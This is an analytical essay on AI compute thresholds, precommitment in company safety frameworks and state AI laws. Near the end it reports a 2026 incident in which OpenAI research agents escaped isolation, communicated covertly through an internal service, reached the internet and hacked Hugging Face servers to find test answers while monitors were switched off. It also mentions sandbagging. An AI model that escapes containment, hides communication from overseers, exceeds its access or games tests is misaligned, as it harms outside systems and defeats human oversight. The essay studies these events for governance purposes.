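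An AI developer that wants to use 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP but settles for 9.9 × 10^24 to stay below the line has bunched. Another developer might use far more compute to train a large model, have that model write the training data for a small one, and count only the small model's own training. If the law permits that count, the developer has complied creatively, because the small model may acquire much of what the large one learned. If the law forbids it, reporting it anyway breaks the law, as the French employers did when they declared false sizes. Each calls for a different remedy, because a lower F reduces bunching, a better definition reduces creative compliance, and audits catch false reports.

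### The lines in force

The main statutory lines use the same measure but attach different duties to it.

| Law | Compute line | Revenue test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Every covered developer publishes a report on each new model and tells the state about critical safety incidents. Those above the revenue line also publish and follow a safety framework |
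| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year | From January 2027, publish and follow a safety framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours |

The EU line is ten times lower than the American one and brings heavier duties, which include testing and reducing risks, while the American laws mostly require disclosure. The band below the line should therefore be wider in Europe, other things being equal. California's heavier duties don't apply to developers with modest revenue, so those developers have little reason to stay below its compute line. SB 53 also counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't escape those duties by training its models through a small subsidiary.

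### What counts as training

Many ordinary engineering choices lower a model's training compute, and developers make them whether or not there is a law:

- **Better algorithms.** *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that improved algorithms are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two and a half years.
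- **More computation in use.** OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved its answers by spending longer on each question. Its smaller sibling, o1-mini, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think that o1-mini would almost certainly have escaped the 10^26 line in California's vetoed SB 1047.
- **Building on existing models.** A developer can fine-tune someone else's model, merge several, or train on data that another model has written.
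- **Many small models.** A team of agents, each below the line, can divide up a task that would otherwise need one large model.

Whether these choices put a model below the line depends on which compute counts under the law. Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The AI Act instead counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, 2 × 10^24 for synthetic data and 1.5 × 10^24 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The final pretraining run alone is well below the 10^25 line, but the cumulative total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is over it.

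SB 53 similarly counts the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, which makes it harder to escape the law by moving work from one stage to another. Ball and Ramakrishnan report industry estimates that the stages after pretraining took 10 to 20 per cent of a model's training compute in 2025, and expect the share to grow.

Modified models need their own rule, because otherwise anyone who slightly adjusted a large model might take on all the original developer's duties. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. SB 1047 would have used a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The two thresholds are equal when the original model was trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If it was trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a modifier could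 use up to 10^26 FLOP under the European rule before becoming responsible, more than three times the SB 1047 limit.

Both tests add a second notch. A company planning a modification slightly above one third has the same reason to trim it as a developer near the main line. If a regulator looked at each modification separately, a company could also split a large modification into several smaller ones.

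Ball and Ramakrishnan list further questions for anyone writing a counting rule. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved point, and the lost work might or might not count. A model that goes on learning after release has no obvious date when training ends. A developer might also use a covered model to discover a much more efficient design, then train a powerful successor below the line, and the law would have to specify whether the successor is covered because its predecessor was. They accept that these questions have answers, but think that developers would exploit differences between the answers, and that auditing the counts would use up scarce regulatory staff without making anyone much safer.

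One proposal would instead apply the law to companies that spend above a set amount a year on AI research and development, with $1 billion as an illustration. This is also a fixed line, so a company slightly above it could trim its budget or classify some of the work as something else. But only a handful of companies are likely to be near the figure, and an annual budget is harder to redesign than a training run.

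### Looking for bunching among models

Nobody appears to have shown that AI models bunch below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models, from 12 developers, that it believed had crossed the European line of 10^25 FLOP. But this count is weak evidence of whether the law deters developers, because the duties for general-purpose models only began to apply that August and because the count leaves out models that stayed below the line.

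A statistical test would have very little data. Suppose that 40 models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. On average, 1.8 of them would fall between 9 × 10^24 and 10^25. Four or more would fall there by chance about 11 per cent of the time, so a researcher using the usual 5 per cent standard would need to find at least five. That would be a bunching measure of about 1.7, or an excess of 170 per cent, far larger than the 20 per cent excess that Sallee and Slemrod could detect among 249 cars. The New York Fed economists had the same difficulty with large banks. They had heard stories of banks hovering just below $50 billion and $250 billion, but with so few banks near each line they found no systematic evidence either way.

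Outsiders also usually have to estimate a model's compute from clues such as the number of chips and the length of training. An estimate 50 per cent too high would put a model trained with 9.5 × 10^24 operations at 1.4 × 10^25, and errors of that size would hide all the bunching in the band.

A cluster below the line could also have an innocent cause. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* observes that frontier models of similar size tend to arrive in waves, one of which included GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1. If a wave happened to fall slightly under 10^25 FLOP, it would look like a response to the law.

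Dean Ball raised a more general difficulty in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, written in 2024, before his paper with Ramakrishnan. Banks generally want to grow, so a bank that stops growing at $9.9 billion is unusual. But developers already try to use less compute because it costs money. A threshold gives them one more reason to do so, which makes it hard to tell how much of any reduction is due to the law.

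This is a good argument against reading much into a fall in average training compute, but it doesn't rule out a bunching test. Methods that need less compute should move models down the whole scale rather than concentrate them just below 10^25. A spike there would still point to the law, much as the spike at .5 did for cars, if there were enough models to detect one.

Ball's practical objection is harder to answer. If lawmakers keep raising the line to follow the frontier, it covers only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller ones soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If lawmakers leave the line alone, falling costs eventually make much of the industry subject to it. Some laws let regulators change the line, but the regulators would still face the same choice.

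### The line as a first filter

*Transformer* defends compute lines as a first filter that would decide only which models a developer has to test, with any restrictions depending on the results. Without this filter, someone would have to run expensive tests on thousands of models that plainly pose no catastrophic risk, and start-ups would be least able to afford it. Alternatives such as the number of users are only available after release. *Transformer* also argues that secret training runs are unlikely, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to a government, with a good chance of getting caught. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* likewise treats compute as a trigger for further scrutiny, and recommends a way to update the threshold.

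This answers the worry about bunching better than the worry about efficiency. A developer that trims its model by a tenth to avoid the European line has a model far smaller than those at the frontier, which remain above the line. The filter misses a model only slightly smaller than the smallest ones it was meant to catch. But a model that matches frontier abilities with a small fraction of the usual compute passes through the filter without anyone trying to evade it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months. *Transformer* suggests counting reinforcement learning and perhaps the compute a model uses to produce answers, or adding a clause for models of similar ability, which it calls "a bit of a fudge". The clause would catch the small, capable model, but someone would have to judge what counts as similar.

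Using the line as a filter also keeps F low if crossing it triggers only tests. The heavy costs then depend on the test results, so developers have an incentive to keep the model's score, rather than its size, below a line.

### When the cut-off is a test score

A developer can hold down a score more easily than it can hold down compute. Under the policy in the earlier example, which clears any model that finishes fewer than five of ten listed research projects, staff could prompt the model carelessly, give it little time, or stop the test once it had finished four. Sallee and Slemrod describe a rule that partly addresses this problem for cars. A manufacturer may repeat a fuel economy test, but it must report every valid result, and the rating is their average. AI policies could similarly require a fixed number of attempts and a minimum effort to draw out the model's abilities.

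Developers also want high scores, since customers compare models on coding and research benchmarks. A regulator could therefore check the results in a company's safety report against those in its advertising, at least for abilities that the company sells. This would not work for biological weapons, because companies do not advertise that ability.

The easiest way for a developer to avoid a bad test result is not to run the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that a law triggered directly by a model's dangerous properties would discourage developers from looking for those properties or disclosing what they found. If compute triggers the duty to test, a developer has to run the test regardless of the result it expects.

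## Commercial pressure and the case for committing in advance

A developer that has run its tests still has to act on the results, and by then it may badly want to release the model. It has spent the money on training, its customers are waiting, and a rival may be weeks behind. A company that expects this can try to settle the question earlier, while less depends on the answer. This is precommitment, which means binding oneself now to a later action because one expects to be tempted away from it. It is probably the most popular argument for writing thresholds as bright-line rules, and it depends on four claims:

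1. When the time comes, the decision-maker will have reasons to choose something other than what it now thinks best.
2. It can see this coming.
3. A fixed rule will take the choice away.
4. The rule will hold under pressure.

### Ulysses and the flood plain

The philosopher Jon Elster took the best-known example of committing in advance from Homer in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to pull the ropes tighter if he begs for release. The crew fill their own ears with wax. For Elster, binding oneself means setting off some process in the outside world that makes the intended later action more likely, so a private resolution doesn't count. The ropes count, and so does the wax, because it leaves control of the ropes with people who cannot hear the song.

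*Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, showed that a decision-maker can benefit from committing in advance even if its wishes never change. For example, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, its best remaining choice is to protect them with dams. People expect this, so they build. The government makes the best available decision each time and still ends up paying for dams, when it would have been better off with a law against building. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

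Deciding case by case whether to release a model can go wrong in two ways. Executives with a finished model may read ambiguous evidence more generously than they would have a year earlier. Even if their judgment stays sound, engineers who expect management to release the model whether or not the new security controls are ready will put other work first. The controls will then be unfinished on release day, and because finishing them would take months, releasing may by then be the better choice. A promise to wait, if engineers believe it, gives them a reason to work on the controls sooner.

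Companies can anticipate commercial pressure. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic wrote that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It is harder to know whether a company's rule will hold under that pressure.

### What it costs to break a rule

No sensible rule holds regardless of the consequences. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) models a government that hands control of inflation to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but can still overrule the banker by accepting a fixed loss. In ordinary times, overruling isn't worth that loss. After a large enough shock it would be, but the banker foresees this and adjusts policy just enough that the government has no reason to step in, so the rule yields without anyone openly breaking it.

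A version for AI, with invented numbers, shows why the cost matters. Suppose releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do 70 units of expected harm, 10 of them to the developer. Pausing will cost the developer between 0 and 100 units, with every amount equally likely, and the developer learns the cost only when it has to decide. Pausing is worthwhile for society as a whole whenever it costs less than 70.

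| Arrangement | The developer pauses if pausing costs | Average total loss |
|---|---|---|
| No promise | Less than 10 | 63.5 |
| A promise that costs 20 to break | Less than 30 | 53.5 |
| A promise that it cannot break | Any amount | 50 |
| A promise that costs 60 to break | Less than 70 | 45.5 |

The totals treat the penalty for breaking the promise as a fine that someone else collects. The best arrangement allows the company to break its promise, but only with a large penalty. A promise with a small penalty is worth something, though less than a rigid one. For a voluntary policy, the penalty is mostly embarrassment, which the company can reduce by amending the policy before breaking it.

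### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied a promise to pause, but a footnote allowed exceptions. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The next version was much broader. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, in which case Anthropic would press the US government to regulate. Many people still read the commitment as binding, and GovAI argues that Anthropic failed to correct them.

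Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

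An appendix lists the promises Anthropic still makes, which depend on its competitors. Once a model meets Anthropic's AI research threshold, the company may still have to delay if it has a clear lead or if its competitors all have strong safety measures. The promise based on its lead lapses when Anthropic no longer believes that lead is significant. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises only to make a significant effort to match it, and won't necessarily delay.

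Conditional promises of this kind are a reasonable response to a collective-action problem, since each developer can agree to be careful if the others are. But Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply, and in those cases it has made no commitment. Under its old policy, by contrast, if it was unsure whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, it treated the threshold as crossed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the list of conditions omits the situation he considers most likely, in which Anthropic has no clear lead over a strong rival with worse safety measures.

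In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Anthropic called this a clarification, because it had always been free to pause. Any company is free to be more careful than its policy requires, so the new sentence states an intention but adds no constraint.

### The defence and the charge of a broken promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it on the day of its release in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He accepts that people could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression. But he says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, which requires only that falling short be embarrassing.

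Karnofsky's best evidence is the filters that Anthropic built for its third safety level. Making models hard to trick into helping with weapons took cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and he believes the company would not have managed it without something like the policy. The next level seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders thought they might well reach that level within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready in time except by stopping development, perhaps for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. Staff could either gamble on long shots or improve security bit by bit and hope that the requirement didn't apply soon. A target that nobody believes can be met does not create the urgency that Kydland and Prescott's argument depends on.

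He also doubts that a company could tell when to pause. There may be a long "grey zone" in which it can no longer show that the risk is low but can't yet persuade anyone that it is high. More than nine months after turning on its third-level safeguards for Claude Opus 4, and after a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused alone in that zone would appear to be raising a false alarm, and some of its rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity.

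Mowshowitz replies that outsiders valued the old levels because they required Anthropic to keep its promises even when that became expensive, or at least to admit that it hadn't. He says the change broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions, and that nothing in the new version binds the company, since Anthropic judges the strength of its own arguments.

The charge is stronger against how Anthropic let people understand the policy than against the amendment itself. The company had reserved the right to revise the policy, and a promise that no longer makes sense is a poor reason to do something harmful. But people rely on what a company appears to promise, and few read the footnotes. Breaking the promise can also damage trust, and Karnofsky's argument doesn't remove that harm. GovAI notes that people may now be less confident that Anthropic will keep its new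 commitments, and a company has less reason to keep its promises if nobody believes them.

Karnofsky considered keeping the old text until Anthropic had to use the escape clause. He decided against it, mainly because staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans, and because abandoning the promise at the last moment might look much worse to other developers. These are fair reasons for acting early. But acting early also meant that the company dropped the promise once it could see that keeping it would require a large sacrifice, which is the situation a precommitment is meant for.

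### A reason not to declare

Karnofsky's most serious complaint about the old policy is that it distorted Anthropic's judgment of its own models. The company knew it would have to pause or slow down alone if it found that a model had crossed either of the two highest thresholds, which covered advanced weapons and dramatically faster AI research. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked these abilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

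Commercial pressure can raise the standard of proof without anyone lying. Suppose a judge at the company thinks the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is p. Declaring a crossing triggers a duty that costs the company D, and wrongly failing to declare one would cost it L. A judge who weighs only these costs declares a crossing when p × L is greater than D, or p is greater than D/L. If L is 100 and D is 5, a 6 per cent chance is enough. If D is 60, the chance must be above 60 per cent, and if D is more than 100, the judge won't declare a crossing however strong the evidence is. The company therefore requires more proof when the consequence is stricter, even though the danger is the same.

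Commercial pressure affects standards more than rules. Under a rule that six completed tasks out of ten count as a crossing, the decision does not depend on anyone's overall judgment of the model. Pressure can still lead a developer to test weakly, which is hard to spot, or to rewrite the rule, which is at least public. Under a standard, pressure can bias the judgment itself, and even the person making it may not notice. Bank supervisors who would rather not close a failing bank face a similar temptation.

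By this reasoning, Anthropic's old policy had close to the worst combination after October 2024, when the company moved from fixed tests to a holistic case: a severe consequence, a loose standard of evidence, and judges employed by the company that would bear the consequence. Anthropic responded by softening the consequence. It could instead have tightened the standard of evidence or let an outsider decide. Mowshowitz endorses the point that if Anthropic cannot trust itself to measure the abilities that would trigger a pause, its experiment in governing itself has failed, though gracefully.

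Later events fit Karnofsky's account. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its AI research threshold, based largely on forecasts. At the time, its policy required little in response to such a finding. It seems unlikely that the company would have volunteered forecasts as grounds for a pause if the policy had required one. The public got an earlier and probably franker warning, but lost the assurance that any particular action would follow.

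### Three ways out

GovAI at first reacted rather negatively to the change but came round to it after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when it fell short, which would have put it behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, but that would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little to the danger, even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures, such as the regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals. GovAI preferred the last option because it thought a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep commitments it won't follow.

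This argument depends heavily on the assumption that Anthropic would not have paused. GovAI already thought a pause unlikely, but if there was a fair chance of one, more was lost. GovAI itself says that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted others to act, and that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending a release would not have the same effect. It also worries that other developers will copy the weaker promises without the extra transparency.

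The options leave out a middle course between a promise Anthropic would drop and one it could never break. Anthropic could have kept the escape clause but made it harder to use, for instance by requiring an outside body to agree that its conditions had been met. Lohmann's model suggests that this kind of arrangement is best. GovAI moves in that direction by proposing further unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or a Board vote before deploying models above a certain level.

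The temptation that GovAI saw in the escape clause also remains under the new arrangement. The Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve a decision only when an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in it, so the chief executive has a reason to conclude that the argument's role was minor.

### Keeping goals without being bound by them

Karnofsky predicted that embarrassment would be enough to make people meet the new goals, as long as the goals were ambitious but achievable. One case offers some early support. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a target of finding holes in its own filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the target on 6 October, using an automated system that it compared with bounties run from April to September. Anthropic had only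 "moderate confidence" when it set the target, so success wasn't a formality. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and the target did not require it to hold back a product.

A better test came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to improve security and alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists the company's measures as voluntary. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Karnofsky had written in February that he didn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Anthropic did slow down, but only by weeks, and the policy did not require it to.

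Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on news of the delay. This is slight evidence against the assumption that any delay is commercially disastrous. However, investors may have been reassured that the delay was so short, and their reaction is little evidence of how they would treat a year-long pause while competitors kept releasing models.

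### When the promise becomes law

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has given some developers' promises legal force. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* that a developer must publish a framework and keep it current. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework. Employees can help catch breaches, because the law protects those who report violations and, as the law firm O'Melveny notes, requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so.

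This makes breaking a promise more expensive, but perhaps not by much. The smallest company covered by these duties has revenue of just over $500 million a year, or about $58 million every six weeks. If a six-week delay cost it 2 per cent of its sales in that period, it would lose more than the maximum penalty for one violation. However, a lawsuit also brings publicity, and a company might commit several violations at once. The law also lets a developer change its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

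The larger effect may be on how companies word their promises. If a company promises to test every three months and its staff finish three days late, as Anthropic's did in 2024, a prosecutor can prove the breach from the dates alone. If it promises to test "regularly", a breach is very hard to prove. Lawyers will notice that a company can avoid this liability by writing a standard instead of a rule, even when the rule would have good effects.

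It is unclear whether this has already influenced anyone. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents, and its own policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense rather than the law's. That may keep its more ambitious statements out of the Attorney General's reach. Mowshowitz asks whether Anthropic calls its targets "goals" to avoid violating the California and New York laws, but doesn't claim to know. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, since well before SB 53 passed, so the law is unlikely to have been the main reason for it.

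In February 2026, in the first public dispute over SB 53, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The two sides disagreed over whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for this model. OpenAI said the safeguards applied only to models with a kind of autonomy that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode objected that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. If ambiguity works as a defence, companies can benefit from writing their frameworks badly.

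Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 also did not cover an incident that summer in which OpenAI's models broke into outside systems. State senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, called this a mistake. California sued OpenAI on 15 November, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). That accusation mostly rests on a standard, whether the safeguards were adequate, and a company can't escape it by publishing a vaguer framework. So far, no company appears to have been penalized simply for departing from its framework.

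California could also reduce the advantage of being vague by specifying how much detail a framework must contain. If every large developer had to state how often it tests, who decides and what happens after a model crosses a threshold, none could gain by leaving those things out. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, list the required level of detail among the choices the state still has to make in carrying out the law. The decision will matter elsewhere because New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

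## How fixed lines and open judgments handle surprises

People who write thresholds can only cover dangers they have thought of, however much detail a law demands. Events can surprise them in three ways. The quantity they measure can stop tracking the danger, an unlisted danger can appear, or a listed danger can appear at a lower level of ability or earlier in a model's life than they expected.

### When the measure stops tracking the danger

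*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper by researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where lawmakers rely on a proxy that fails to serve the law's purpose. The term is borrowed from AI research, where designers misspecify a system if they reward it for something other than what they want. For example, OpenAI researchers once rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to win races. It learned to drive in tight circles collecting power-ups and never finished the course.

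One of the paper's cases is the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Record companies and the makers of taping equipment had long disagreed about whether home taping was legal. Congress allowed it but charged a royalty on digital recording equipment, which it expected to be digital audio tape recorders. The Act's definition of a digital musical recording left out anything on a computer hard drive. The tape recorders never caught on. The record industry later sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, and lost because the Rio copied music from a hard drive. The court acknowledged that its decision would "effectively eviscerate the Act", since any device could avoid the Act by passing the music through a computer.

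Distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's output, can get around a compute threshold in much the same way. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that lawmakers dropped that provision in March 2026 to match California's wording.

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also make training compute a weaker proxy for ability. An operation used for reinforcement learning counts the same as one used for pretraining, but it may add more ability. Developers don't count the compute a model uses to answer questions after release, though it can change what the model does. During the July 2026 tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI varied how much its models reasoned. The longer a model worked, the more likely it was to probe the systems around it, though its training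 compute was the same.

The American line of 10^26 operations is becoming underinclusive and overinclusive at the same time. No model on the market had crossed it when it was set in October 2023. If better algorithms have kept doubling what each operation can achieve every nine months, a result that took 10^26 operations then would have taken about 6 × 10^24 by December 2026, which is below even the European line. The American line also covers more models than intended. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which means the number would nearly double each year.

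A standard such as "poses a serious risk" can't become outdated in this way, because it is defined by the danger itself. The people applying it still rely on measurements, though, and those can become outdated too, as Anthropic's software tasks did once its models could pass them. An outdated compute threshold is at least easy to spot, since anyone can compare a small model's scores with those of a larger one above the threshold. Outsiders have a much harder time telling whether a company's staff still interpret evidence as they did for weaker models.

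### Dangers missing from the list

OpenAI's framework sets thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI adds an area only if it meets five criteria, including that the company can measure the ability. That is sensible, since nobody can apply a threshold to an ability they can't measure. But it also means that a danger has no threshold while people still understand it poorly, which is when it is most likely to surprise them.

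OpenAI puts some of these abilities on a second list, for further research. One is "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. Another is sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse in tests than in real use. The company lists possible responses to these abilities but sets no High or Critical level for them.

Lists also reflect choices that other people would make differently. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models includes harmful manipulation among its four systemic risks. If a new model turned out to be alarmingly good at manipulating people, the European code would apply but OpenAI's thresholds would not.

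A broad standard, such as a duty to avoid unreasonable risk, would cover an unlisted danger without amendment. Somebody still has to recognize the danger, and people are quicker to recognize things they have a name for. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI admitted that its agents' behavior, some of which staff had seen weeks earlier, did not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

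### The Hugging Face breach

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It intended the agents (copies of a model using tools to work on tasks) to work separately, and many of them to have no internet access. Some agents found that they could leave notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. By late May they had also used the service to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed both the notes and the internet use.

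On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. By 4 July the agents had overloaded the service and it went down. OpenAI closed the holes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the incident did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

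Within a day, agents had built a new board and were back on the internet. They were looking for answers to their test questions, and some guessed that Hugging Face might have them. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into its systems, ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also broke into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July.

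Cotra helped METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to investigate. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) explains that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and 700 of them worked together on the attack. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately. The test itself was part of the cause. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, although a few refused to take part in the attack.

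OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But before the breach, OpenAI concentrated its monitors on the work it considered riskiest, mainly internal use of frontier models and large training runs, and did not run them on these tests. It had also left off the safeguards it gives customers, partly to measure what the models could do without them.

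### A gap in the rule or a mistake in judgment

On one reading, OpenAI's framework left a gap. Its safeguards depend on a model's level and on what the company is doing with it. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires protection against misuse before outside release, and protection against the model's own misbehavior before "large-scale internal deployment". It requires the full set of safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, only for models rated Critical. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High. The research model that did most of the damage was of similar scale.

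A test of an unreleased prototype is not an outside release. It is probably not a large-scale internal deployment either, although someone could argue that it is, since more than a thousand agents were involved. The text did not clearly require OpenAI to monitor the test. It did require security controls during development, and OpenAI had tested the isolated environment that the agents escaped from.

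In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in the framework that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might bypass the company's isolation and monitoring. But it tied the matching safeguards to a later stage than the one where the problem appeared. Other companies probably expected the problem to appear later too, since Axios reports that Anthropic's and Meta's models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

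The other reading is that people made bad decisions. No rule stopped OpenAI from monitoring its tests, and it chose where to monitor by estimating the risk. According to The Next Web, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the monitoring was missing because the company had underestimated the model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote of the breach that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models", as quoted in The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*.

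This mistake looks avoidable. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, Barry (2026) writes that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had led Epoch AI to expect frontier models to be capable of such an attack. OpenAI's own rating also suggested this, because a model is rated High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or find and exploit useful flaws by itself. It was much harder to predict that hundreds of agents meant to be isolated would work together. That reasonably excuses OpenAI for not expecting a message board in April, but by 27 June staff had found one and still let the test continue.

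If the gap was the problem, OpenAI should make its safeguards depend on what a model can do, regardless of where it is running. It has since moved in that direction by requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. If judgment was the problem, it also matters who can stop a test and what happens while they are unsure. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can approve restarting a run.

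Both readings are right, though I think the gap matters more for the monitoring and judgment matters more for the response. A fixed monitoring rule would have worked even though OpenAI misjudged the model. But more alarms would not have helped much if staff had treated them like the one on 27 June. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for disproving a serious alarm more directly addresses how staff handle alarms. Simply extending the framework's High safeguards to tests would have achieved less. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High standard as so vague that its test, whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, could apply to any level of danger.

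OpenAI's new monitoring rule depends on the capability of a single model, but the company found that agents sharing their work could achieve far more than any one of them alone. A large group of agents running on a model weaker than Sol might therefore be dangerous without triggering the rule.

### Ways to repair a line

Lawmakers have several ways to correct a threshold that has gone wrong:

| Mechanism | Who can act | How fast | Use so far |
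|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Drafting time, then normally three months for objections, extendable to six | None that changed the compute line, which is still 10^25 |
| Rebuttal of the EU presumption | The developer makes its case and the Commission decides | The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the line, and can argue its case then. The Commission has no deadline | No successful rebuttal appears to be public |
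| Catch-all clause in the AI Act | The Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel | No fixed timetable | No designation of a model below the line appears to be public |
| Annual review under California's SB 53 | The Department of Technology recommends and the Legislature decides | First review due by 1 January 2027. An ordinary bill would then take about another year to come into force | No change to the definition yet |
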